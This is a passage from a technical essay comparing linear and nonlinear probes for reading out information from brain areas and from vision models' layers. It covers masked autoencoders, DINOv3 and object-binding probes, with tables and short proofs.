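The last two terms are an ordinary linear decoder. The rest computes weighted sums of the responses (one for each vector **e**ᵢ), squares them, and adds the squares with weights λᵢ. On IT, this decoder significantly outperformed the linear one and came close to the best nonlinear decoder tested. Its performance on IT also roughly matched that of a linear decoder on perirhinal cortex, which suggests that perirhinal cortex might perform a similar computation on its input from IT.

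The squaring has the same effect as in the edge example. Weak and strong edges give filter outputs with the same mean, zero, but different variances, 0.5 and 2 respectively. Squaring turns this difference in variance into a difference in mean, which a linear readout can use. In *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*, Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust compare the step to the energy model of V1 and conclude that most of the match information in IT lies in such variances.

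Like other nonlinear readouts, the quadratic decoder has more to estimate: 13,694 weights for 164 neurons, compared with 164 for a linear decoder.

IT does contain some linear match information. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, used a harder search task in which the target could appear at different positions and sizes and on different backgrounds. They found a linearly separable signal for matches in IT, and it reflected the monkeys' mistakes. The earlier result therefore shows a difference of degree between two areas, for one property in one task.

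It is still the best example here of what conclusion 4 describes, since a linear decoder missed much of the information in a high-level area. But the decoder failed because of how the population combined two pieces of information. And a linear readout worked better in the next area, whereas it should have worked worse if conclusion 4 were right.

### From image to response, and from response to property

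A linear probe can still decode an image property from a response that is nonlinear in that property, because a probe predicts the property from the response, whereas an encoding model predicts the response from the image. For example, if a voxel's response equals contrast to the power 0.3, roughly the exponent that Kay and colleagues found in human visual cortex, the response is 0.50 at 10% contrast, 0.76 at 40% and 0.94 at 80%. A straight line fits this relationship poorly, but a threshold of 0.76 on the response separates images above 40% contrast from those below it without error, because the response always rises with contrast.

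A linear probe that had to predict the exact contrast from this one response would make errors, because it can't undo the curve. Whether the nonlinearity matters therefore depends on the property being predicted as well as the response. It doesn't stop the probe from predicting a label with a single cut-off, but it distorts predictions of a continuous quantity.

Neuroscientists have long reported together the two findings that conclusion 4 treats as incompatible. Pagan and colleagues describe responses at later stages as "highly nonlinear". They note that researchers have had more success decoding tasks from these responses, generally with linear decoders, than predicting the responses from stimuli.

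### One voxel or a whole population

The fMRI measurements also concern one voxel at a time, whereas a probe combines all the units in a layer. Suppose three units prefer objects at positions −1 (left), 0 (centre) and 1 (right), and each responds with 1 to its preferred position and 0 to the others. As an object moves from left to right, the centre unit's response goes 0, 1, 0, which is not linear in position. But a linear probe can recover the position exactly by subtracting the left unit's response from the right unit's.

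JNE and the compressive exponent would each score these units separately. Neither measures how the units complement one another, which determines whether a linear probe succeeds. DiCarlo and Cox make a similar point about neurons, comparing the study of single IT neurons to "studying feathers to understand flight". In their simulation, no single IT neuron tolerated every change in pose or position, but the population separated the faces cleanly.

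Pooling can also hide a property that a probe would find. If a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons that respond to faces and neurons that respond to houses, its response is the same for a photograph of either. A probe with access to the individual neurons could tell the photographs apart by giving the two groups opposite weights.

### Decoding from voxel patterns

Because of both differences, a linear decoder fitted to many voxels is a better fMRI counterpart to a probe than an encoding model. Ciferri and colleagues found that such decoders did no worse than nonlinear ones, even in higher visual areas.

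Patterns across voxels also show that information about one property can increase with depth while information about another decreases. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared how similar the response patterns to different images were in human V1 and in ventral temporal cortex, which contains several higher visual areas. For one set of images, its measure of category information rose from −6% in V1 to 40% in the front part of ventral temporal cortex, while its measure of shape information fell from 18% to 10%. This is only indirect evidence about what a linear readout could extract, because these measures are based on pattern similarity rather than a linear decoder's accuracy.

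A decoder can use signals that no neuron uses, so its success doesn't show that the brain reads out the property in the same way. Hung and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. Probes have the same limitation, because later layers may ignore the activation direction that a probe relies on.

When a linear probe with enough data fails on the full activations of a network layer, the layer either lacks the information or holds it in a form that requires a nonlinear readout. Failure is harder to interpret in fMRI, because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which may have hidden the property.

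### A stronger version of the analogy

The brain evidence would be more relevant to probes if it compared linear and nonlinear decoders of the same neural population. Suppose that, with equal numbers of neurons and equal amounts of data, the nonlinear decoder's advantage for some property grew from early to higher visual areas. If linear readouts could extract similar properties from a model's layers and the corresponding visual areas, it would be reasonable to expect linear probes to miss more of that property in the model's late layers.

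This argument has to be made separately for each property, and the recordings don't support a general version. Nonlinear classifiers had no advantage for object category, even in IT. They had a clear advantage for target matches in IT, but a linear decoder did well at the next stage. A network that classifies single photographs has no remembered target, so the nearest equivalent would be another property that depends on the relation between two pieces of information.

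Good linear encoding models actually give a reason for optimism about linear probes. Suppose a weighted sum of a late layer's activations **h** predicted every response in a higher visual area exactly, so that **r** = *M***h** + **c**. If a linear decoder could then extract some property from the area with the score **w** · **r** + *k*, substituting for **r** gives

**w** · (*M***h** + **c**) + *k* = (*M*ᵀ**w**) · **h** + (**w** · **c** + *k*)

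The right-hand side is a linear probe on the layer, and its score equals the left-hand side for every image. Any property that is linearly decodable from the area would then be linearly decodable from the layer too.

Real encoding models leave part of the response unexplained, and a property could depend on that part, so the result holds only approximately. The converse doesn't hold, because the layer may contain information that *M* discards. A property could therefore be linearly decodable from the model even if decoding it from brain responses requires a nonlinear decoder.

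## What do linear and nonlinear probes find at each depth of a vision model?

For class labels, linear probes usually become more accurate towards the last layers of a vision model, and nonlinear probes tend to improve on them least there. This pattern is the opposite of what Conclusion 4 predicts. It is weaker for images unlike the model's training data, and for properties such as distance. Masked autoencoders are the main exception, because a linear probe on their last layer misses much of what other readouts can recover.

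### The first layer-by-layer results

Alain and Bengio probed two convolutional networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, both trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 consists mainly of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The table shows how often a probe after each block misclassified new photographs.

| Probe position | Channels | Error |
|---|---|---|
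| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Across the 16 blocks, the error rose only at block 8, by one percentage point. The error also fell almost without interruption in Inception v3.

Part of this trend comes from the method. Alain and Bengio averaged each ResNet-50 channel over all positions, so the probe received 256 numbers after block 1 and 2,048 after block 16. At the input, it would have received only the average red, green and blue values. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, even though blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels.

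The later layers put information about the category into a form that a linear probe can use, without adding to that information, as in the untangling account of the visual system. This can happen even without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

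### Why training favours the last layer

An image classifier ends in a linear classifier, softmax(*W***h** + *b*), where **h** is the last layer's activations. Training penalises the network for giving the correct category a low probability. Since the final step can only draw flat boundaries between categories, training adjusts the earlier weights to make the categories as linearly separable as possible in **h**. A linear probe for the same categories could copy *W* and *b*, so it should do about as well as the network itself.

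Earlier layers have no such requirement. If **h**ₖ is the activations at layer *k*, and *g* stands for all the layers after it, the network's output is

softmax(*W* *g*(**h**ₖ) + *b*)

Training makes the categories linearly separable in *g*(**h**ₖ), but not necessarily in **h**ₖ. Alain and Bengio therefore describe separability in the middle layers as a by-product, and were surprised by how steadily it increased. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use the same reasoning to argue that nonlinear probes are especially suitable for early and intermediate layers.

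By the same formula, a nonlinear probe made of *g* and the final classifier would match the network's own accuracy from any layer. If we take the 31% error after block 16 as the network's error, this probe would beat the linear one by 63 percentage points at block 1 and 20 at block 13, and would match it at block 16.

This is an extreme case. A probe at block 1 would contain nearly the whole network, so its success would reveal little about block 1 (probe capacity is a separate problem). It would also receive information about where everything is in the image, whereas the linear probes received only averages over positions. But for the categories a network learned to classify, early layers are where a nonlinear probe can improve most on a linear one.

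### Small nonlinear probes

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) compared linear probes with nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. They used a ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They fitted the probes to half of a set of photographs corrupted with effects such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, and tested them on the other half.

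Each cell shows the accuracy of the linear probe, followed by that of the nonlinear probe.

| Layer | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-to-last | 74.6%, 75.1% | 30.4%, 34.1% | 73.5%, 75.5% | 42.0%, 43.4% |
| Third-to-last | 75.7%, 75.7% | 42.7%, 41.2% | 75.2%, 77.1% | 41.8%, 43.3% |
| Second-to-last | 70.8%, 71.3% | 45.0%, 45.8% | 76.0%, 77.1% | 47.5%, 47.8% |
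| Last | 70.3%, 71.0% | 44.0%, 44.3% | 74.7%, 74.5% | 47.7%, 47.5% |

Uselis and Oh write that nonlinear probes helped particularly at the third-to-last layer. Their figures support this only for the ViT, and even there nonlinear probes helped about as much at the fourth-to-last layer. At ResNet18's third-to-last layer, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one on CIFAR-100. The figures show more clearly that nonlinear probes barely helped at the last layer, where their average gain over linear probes across the four columns was 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 at the fourth-to-last layer.

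The comparison covers only the last four layers, and it may understate the nonlinear probe's advantage in the earlier of these. ResNet18's fourth-to-last layer outputs 8,192 numbers per photograph, so the nonlinear probe had to learn more than 4 million weights from about 5,000 photographs.

Linear probes also did not always work best on the last layer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, a linear probe did 5.4 points better on ResNet18's third-to-last layer than on its last layer. The nonlinear probe on the last layer recovered only 0.7 points of this difference, so the last layer had probably lost some of the information or made it less reliable, rather than just coding it nonlinearly.

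Layer size doesn't explain the difference. When Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 numbers, the third-to-last layer still led by 4.7 points. On uncorrupted photographs, accuracy generally increased towards the last layer.

One possible explanation is neural collapse, in which the activations for all images of a category converge on that category's average. Uselis and Oh found that collapse was strongest at the last layer. Collapse makes the training categories easy to separate, but it may remove differences between images that would help classify corrupted images.

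### Class labels in current models

The same pattern appears in much larger models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* covers 15 vision transformers and 18 labelled image datasets. The models come from four families. ViT was trained with labels, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were trained without them, and AIMv2 was trained to predict image patches and text one after another.

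The best linear probe was most often on the last layer, but the best layer depended on the images. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv3, a probe on the last layer's output classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and no other location in the model improved on this by more than 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings, a probe on the last layer's output was 61.0% accurate, compared with 68.0% at the best location. Probes on intermediate layers clearly outperformed those on the last layer on Quickdraw in all four model families.

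These gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best location using the test images. But another of their experiments supports the explanation based on training. They probed a ViT before and after fine-tuning, which continues training the whole model on the new images and labels. Before fine-tuning, probes on intermediate layers were the most accurate on heavily corrupted photographs, but afterwards accuracy increased all the way to the last layer.

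The researchers also probed different points within each layer. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best location was among the hidden units of a layer's feedforward network, just after its nonlinear step. A linear probe there resembles a nonlinear probe on the feedforward network's input, with part of the model serving as the probe's first stage.

At the last layer, probing these hidden units instead of the layer's output raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3, again for the 307-million-parameter versions. The hidden units usually outnumber the values in the output, which could explain some of the gain. One extra nonlinear step therefore seems to matter little for class labels at the end of these models, especially DINOv3.

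### Distance, position and other spatial properties

Spatial information is often easiest to read out before the last layer. *DINOv3* (2025) tests every layer of the largest DINOv3 model, which has 40 layers and 7 billion parameters. Linear probes for ImageNet categories and for the content of each part of an image improved smoothly with depth. A linear probe for distance from the camera did best around layer 32. Performance also peaked around that layer on two tasks that need no trained probe, following objects through a video and matching points on the same object across views. The last layer was only slightly worse on these three spatial tasks.

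*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that linear predictions of distance kept improving with depth in the smaller DINOv3-Large. The study fitted a separate regression to each of 100 indoor photographs at each of the model's 24 layers, so each regression could exploit patterns specific to one room. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a single linear probe would work across photographs, and it doesn't clearly conflict with the earlier peak in the larger model.

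Information about a patch's position seems to become less prominent with depth. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) measures how much of the variance in DINOv3's activations comes from position-sensitive channels, and finds that this share gradually falls in later layers. Position could still be linearly decodable there, because a linear probe can give a large weight to a channel that varies little.

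The drop towards the last layer is much larger in Perception Encoder, which was trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that the model's intermediate layers rivalled DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating distance, but in almost all cases performance then fell quickly towards the last layer.

| Model | Property | Readout | Where it peaks |
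|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Training categories | Linear | Last block |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | ImageNet categories | Linear | Near the end |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Distance | Linear | Around layer 32 of 40 |
| DINOv3-Large | Distance | Linear, refitted for each photograph | Near the end |
| Perception Encoder | Object detection, distance | Nonlinear decoders | Intermediate layers |

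The limits of linear probes can't explain the drop in Perception Encoder, because the researchers used nonlinear decoders for detection and distance. If the last layer still coded this information, but nonlinearly, the decoders should have had a good chance of recovering it.

The researchers suggest that the final layers mainly build the single vector that the model compares with text. In their 24-layer version, the best layer for detecting objects was about six layers before the end. They then trained the largest version further as part of a system that gives written answers to questions about images. After this training, the last layer was best for every category of language task they tested, including locating objects from a description, which the training did not cover. The best layer had also moved to the end in the fine-tuning experiment, where the model's output was also used for a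 new task.

### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder is trained on images with most of their patches hidden, and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the remaining patches. The encoder's last layer passes its patch embeddings to a separate transformer decoder, so training doesn't require categories to be linearly separable or one vector to summarise the image.

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced masked autoencoders in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2022). Their models did poorly with linear probes but very well after fine-tuning. For a large model, retraining only the last transformer layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% with a linear probe to 81.0%. They concluded that the features were strong but less linearly separable than those of some other models.

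Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of this, because it changes the features as well as the readout. An attention probe leaves the model unchanged. Like the attention readouts for brain responses, it chooses which patches to draw on in each image, then passes their weighted average to a linear classifier. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear and attention probes on the last layers of many models. These are its ImageNet results:

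| Model | Training task | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, small | Reconstruct hidden patches | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, base | Reconstruct hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, large | Reconstruct hidden patches | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| DiT | Generate images | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| CLIP, large | Match images with text | 82.3% | 83.4% |
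| DINOv2, large | Learn image and patch features without labels | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| DINOv3, large | Learn image and patch features without labels | 86.6% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning the small, base and large masked autoencoders gave accuracies of 80.6%, 83.6% and 85.9%. The attention probe recovered about half of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning in the small and base models, and about a third in the large one. These fractions are approximate because the fine-tuning results come from the original study, which used a different training procedure.

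Not every model that learns by filling in hidden patches gains much from an attention probe. CAPI, which predicts abstract features of the hidden patches instead of their pixels, gained only 2.1 points, from 81.5% with a linear probe to 83.6% with an attention probe. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), which introduced CAPI, uses an attention probe because the model learns no single vector for the whole image. But a linear probe did almost as well, so lacking such a vector doesn't by itself make linear probes inadequate.

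### Spread over patches or coded nonlinearly?

A linear probe can fail on a masked autoencoder for two reasons. The information may be clear in some patch embeddings but diluted when the probe averages all of them, or each embedding may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

Averaging patches dilutes information about an object. If a dog covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, it contributes about 10% of the average and the background contributes 90%. Differences between backgrounds can obscure the differences between dogs and cats, even if a linear classifier could tell the two animals apart from their patches alone. A linear probe could avoid averaging by giving each position its own weights, but with 768 numbers per patch and 1,000 categories, it would need about 150 million weights. It would also have to learn to recognise a dog separately at every position.

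In the base masked autoencoder, averaging all patches equally dilutes the information available to a linear classifier, which scored 66.7% on that average. Using one learned query to set each patch's contribution raised accuracy to 71.7% and added only 768 parameters. This probe still passes a weighted average of the original embeddings to a linear classifier, so the five-point gain came from weighting some patches more than others. With 64 queries and a learned linear map, accuracy reached 75.6%.

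More elaborate nonlinear probes did little better. The 64-query probe beat one that added a new transformer layer, including its feedforward network. If the embeddings encoded much more category information nonlinearly, we might expect the extra layer to find it.

Kaiming He and colleagues also found evidence for nonlinear coding. When they retrained only the feedforward half of the large model's last layer, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.1%. This half processes each patch separately, so it can't select patches as attention does. It also started from useful pretrained weights, which may explain why it helped more than a new layer on top. Nonlinear coding and dilution are probably both partly right, but the evidence for dilution is cleaner because the features stayed fixed.

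The one-query attention probe computes each patch's match score as a weighted sum of the patch's embedding. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) instead uses a small two-layer network to compute the score. That network can use nonlinearly coded information to weight the patches, so the probe's gains are harder to attribute to dilution alone.

Differences of about a point between probes may come from training rather than from the information in the features. Adding a linear map before the linear classifier raised the plain average's score from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear maps in a row can express only what a single one can, so the improvement must come from how training went. The gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points for DINOv2 and DINOv3 are therefore weak evidence that their last layers contain category information that linear probes can't extract.

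Masked autoencoders therefore show that a linear probe can miss a lot of the information in a late layer. These comparisons cover only the last layer, so they don't show that the problem grows with depth. The training task seems to matter more than depth, since DINOv3's last layer is just as deep as that of a masked autoencoder of the same size.

### Edges, colours and curves in early layers

Conclusion 4 also includes the claim that linear probes suit early layers, which is true for the simple features these layers compute directly. The best-studied example is InceptionV1, an older relative of Inception v3. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a first layer made up mostly of edge filters and colour-contrast filters. Lines, small curves and textures appear over the next few layers, followed by larger curves and object boundaries.

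A linear probe can easily read an edge with a particular position, orientation and light–dark pattern, or the contrast between two colours at a given place, because a single filter responds to each. After a ReLU, a linear probe can also read edge strength regardless of the light–dark pattern, as in the earlier example with four rectified units.

Curves are harder for a linear probe to detect when their position varies. Suppose an early layer has two edge units at each of two locations, and a curve is present when both units at the same location are active.

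| Image | Left location | Right location | Contains a curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | No |

If the curve could only appear on the left, a linear probe could add the two left units and check whether the sum is above 1.5. But the activations of A and B add up to the same totals as those of C and D, so no linear probe can classify all four images, for the same reason as in the "exactly one" example.

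The next layer can compute ReLU(edge 1 + edge 2 − 1) at each location. This equals 1 where there is a curve and 0 elsewhere, so a linear probe only has to add the results from the two locations. The linear probe therefore fails in the earlier layer and succeeds in the later one, even though the property is a simple visual feature.

A nonlinear probe could detect the curve from the earlier layer, but only if its input included the position of each edge. If the researcher first averages each edge unit over the two locations, all four images produce the same two numbers, so no probe can distinguish them. Averaging over positions, as Alain and Bengio did for ResNet-50, can therefore make an early layer look less informative than it is.

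InceptionV1 does contain units like those in the second step. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of neurons that each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. They tested the neurons on photographs and on artificial curves they could rotate, and each neuron's response fell as a curve turned away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

Studying neurons one at a time can miss features that are spread over several of them. As Davies and Khakzar point out, a single neuron can also represent several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address both problems by describing a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In a common version, each feature's strength is

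*f* = ReLU(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **w** can draw on every neuron in the layer. Gorton applied this method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). It revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family, and it split some neurons with mixed responses into more specific features.

The part of the formula inside the ReLU has the same form as a linear probe. A researcher with labelled examples of a missing curve orientation could therefore look for it with a linear probe, even though no single neuron represents it. Unlike the probe, the sparse autoencoder can find such features without anyone naming them first.

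## Which properties of late layers do linear probes miss?

Linear probes miss relations between two patches, such as whether both belong to the same object. The probe's formula cannot express these relations at any depth. Linear probes also miss many combinations of attributes when a single vector represents a scene with many objects. This failure is closer to what conclusion 4 describes, because a linear probe could succeed if the layer were organised differently.

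### Two patches of one object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision transformers encode which patches belong together, a grouping called binding. They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with each object outlined. Each probe took two patch embeddings, *x* and *y*, from the same layer and predicted whether the patches lay on the same object.

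| Probe | Score for a pair |
|---|---|
| Linear | *w* · *x* + *w* · *y* + *b* |
| Diagonal quadratic | Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *b* |
| Full quadratic | (*Ux*) · (*SUy*) + *b* |
| Class-based | *p* · *q*, where *p* = softmax(*Cx* + *c*) and *q* = softmax(*Cy* + *c*) |

For the first three probes, a sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability. The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each entry of *x* only by the corresponding entry of *y*. The full quadratic probe first uses the matrix *U* to reduce each embedding to a much shorter vector, so it can also multiply entries at different positions. *S* is a diagonal matrix that flips the sign of some products.

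The class-based probe predicts what kind of object each patch shows and then compares the predictions. When both predictions are certain, a dog patch and a chair patch score 0, and two dog patches score 1, even if they come from different dogs.

In DINOv2-Large, both quadratic probes clearly outperformed the linear one. From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. It outperformed the class-based probe, so the embeddings contain information beyond the kind of object. It also outperformed the diagonal probe, so this information isn't confined to a few separate entries.

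Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The table shows the quadratic probe's best accuracy in each model, with depth running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Depth of best layer | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
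| ViT-Large, trained with labels | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP, large | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The masked autoencoder, which also did poorly with linear probes for class labels, barely beat the baseline even with a quadratic probe. In every model except DINOv2-Small, the best layer came before the last one.

In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe consistently outperformed the linear probe only in the middle layers, which seems to fit the prediction from conclusion 4. But the linear probe has a disadvantage that doesn't depend on the layer.

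### Why adding cannot replace comparing

The following proof is not in the paper, but it needs only the linear probe's formula. Each patch adds its own amount to the score, whatever the other patch is:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *g*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*/2

Suppose, for simplicity, that all patches on one object have the embedding *A* and all patches on another have the embedding *B*. Then

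*s*(*A*, *A*) + *s*(*B*, *B*) = 2*g*(*A*) + 2*g*(*B*) = 2*s*(*A*, *B*)

The mixed pair's score is therefore exactly halfway between the scores of the two same-object pairs. Any threshold low enough to accept both same-object pairs also accepts the mixed pair.

For example, let *A* = (1, 0) and *B* = (0, 1), and give the linear probe the weights (3, 1) and no constant:

| Pair | Same object? | Linear score | Product score, *x* · *y* |
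|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *A* | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| *B*, *B* | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| *A*, *B* | No | 4 | 0 |

A threshold of 5 on the linear score rejects the mixed pair, but it also rejects *B*, *B*. Other weights only change which pair the probe misclassifies. A threshold of 0.5 on the product score classifies all three pairs correctly.

Real patches on the same object have different embeddings. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ lie on one object and *b*₁ and *b*₂ on another, then

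*s*(*a*₁, *a*₂) + *s*(*b*₁, *b*₂) = *s*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + *s*(*a*₂, *b*₂)

If both pairs on the left score above the threshold, at least one mixed pair on the right does too. This is the same obstacle as in the "exactly one" example. Separate weights for the two patches wouldn't remove it.

The proof doesn't require *g* to be linear. Even if a deep network computed *g* from each patch, the probe would fail as long as it only added the two results. The proof also doesn't depend on where the embeddings come from, so it applies to the first layer, the last layer and raw pixels. The linear probe has the same limitation at every layer, but the gap between the two probes can grow with depth because the quadratic probe decodes more from the middle layers.

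An additive probe can beat the baseline without comparing the two patches. Suppose half of a photograph's patches show sky and the rest are spread evenly over eight small objects. A random pair of patches then lies on two different objects 71.9% of the time. A probe that scores sky patches 1 and all others 0, and labels a pair "same object" only when the scores add up to 2, is right for 96.9% of pairs, even though it wrongly rejects every pair that lies on the same small object. Some of the quadratic probe's accuracy on ADE20K could come from large backgrounds in the same way.

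*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) used images that rule out this shortcut. Each image contained two copies of a randomly shaped blob, identical in colour and texture, and in about half the pairs both members came from the same copy. By the argument above, an additive probe gets at most about 75% of pairs right on these images.

Tartaglini and Lepori trained quadratic probes on every layer of several vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP. They tested the probes on intact blobs and on blobs whose outlines they had broken up by rotating or rearranging the patches. The probes usually did better on the intact blobs, so the models use the continuity of an outline to group patches. But accuracy on the broken blobs was still far above the 50.1% baseline, so the models also use other cues, probably including how close together the patches are.

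### What each patch contributes

The full quadratic probe is nonlinear only in the pair. It applies a linear map to each patch and then compares the results. If we hold *x* fixed, its score is

*v* · *y* + *b*, where *v* = *U*ᵀ*SUx*

This is a linear probe on *y* whose weights depend on the first patch. Each patch's contribution is therefore linearly accessible, but the relation between the patches is not.

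Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They made an image of four identical red cars, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They then subtracted the embedding of each patch in the first car from the embeddings of the matching patches in the other three. The differences formed three linearly separable clusters, one for each of those three cars.

A linear classifier could thus tell these cars apart within this image, but not easily across photographs, because a label such as "second car" has no fixed meaning. A probe that assigned each patch to a numbered object and then compared the numbers did worse than the quadratic probe.

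The model's attention layers can compute this kind of comparison, because they also multiply linear projections of two patches. Li and colleagues report two examples from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, in which the quadratic probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20. These correlations are modest, which is unsurprising because attention has many other functions.

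### Disturbing the signal

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by altering the part of each layer-18 embedding that the quadratic probe reads. They either shuffled this part among the patches of an image or moved it towards the average for the patch's object. They then retrained linear classifiers to label each patch's class or its individual object.

| Change at layer 18 | Class accuracy | Individual object accuracy | DINO training loss |
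|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Shuffled, ratio 0.5 | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| Shuffled completely | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to object average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced by object average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Complete shuffling reduced accuracy for individual objects by a fifth and for classes by about a ninth. We would expect this if the altered part helps to separate individual objects. The loss also rose, which suggests that the information is useful for DINOv2's training task.

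But shuffling any part of the embeddings could do some damage, and the altered part may also contain other information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and that their evidence doesn't establish a causal link to performance on other tasks.

### Distance and class

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined which same-object pairs these probes recognise. For pairs on the same object, the probability of a correct answer fell as the patches moved further apart, roughly following

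*P*(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and *c* is a floor that doesn't depend on distance. In an early layer of DINOv3-Large, the probability for objects covering at least 64 patches was 0.74 for patches less than three apart, 0.60 at six to ten, and 0.50 beyond 22. The values were similar for smaller objects at the same distances, so distance mattered more than object size.

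On COCO, another photo dataset, λ was about 5.5 and the floor about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halved about every 3.8 patches. CLIP gave a similar curve. The masked autoencoder's overall score was too close to chance for the analysis.

Some of this decline is unsurprising, because nearby patches tend to look alike. Singal gives more importance to the floor, which seems to reflect the object's class. In DINOv2, the probe was 13.5 points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. In DINOv3, the gap was 12.5 points. A simple similarity threshold on the embeddings had gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points. The quadratic probe's answers therefore seem to combine information about nearby patches with information about class, and they are far from a complete record of which patches form each object.

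Singal reports the same decline with a probe described as linear, which seems to contradict the proof. But its formula is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · (*x* ⊙ *y*) + *b*

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is exactly Li and colleagues' diagonal quadratic probe. It is linear in the products but quadratic in the pair, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The two studies report different results for the later layers of DINOv2. In a test image with several red cars, Li and colleagues found that middle layers separated the cars and later layers increasingly represented them as one object. Across many photographs, Singal found that the same-class gap was largest in the middle, at 13.5 points, and only 4.0 points at the last layer. Some of the cars in Li and colleagues' image were exact duplicates, which are rare in ordinary photographs, so this image may exaggerate how much later layers merge objects.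 Singal measured only four layers per model.

### Conjunctions of attributes

A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a red circle and a blue square. If a model's image vector were the sum of one vector for each colour and one for each shape, both scenes would have the same image vector, and no probe could tell them apart. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* proposes testing models on pairs of images that differ only in which colour goes with which shape.

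*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information a vector contains beyond such a list of features. The images used eight colours and eight shapes, which gives 64 possible objects. Each image showed 18 objects made from six of the colours and six of the shapes. A probe had to predict whether each of the 64 possible objects was present. Always answering "absent" would be right 71.9% of the time.

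Once we know which colours and shapes are present, 32.9 bits of uncertainty remain about which objects they form. The last column shows how many of these bits each probe resolved on the final layer of DINOv2-Large.

| Probe | Input | Reduction in errors | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Class token | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Class token | 63.0% | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | Class token | 64.4% | 42.4% |
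| Attention, then quadratic | Patch embeddings | 96.8% | 94.1% |

The linear probe's two scores look inconsistent partly because every probe also received the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed list. Each image contains exactly 18 objects, so these answers help a probe predict the rest and make fewer errors even without using the class token. The measure in bits corrects for this.

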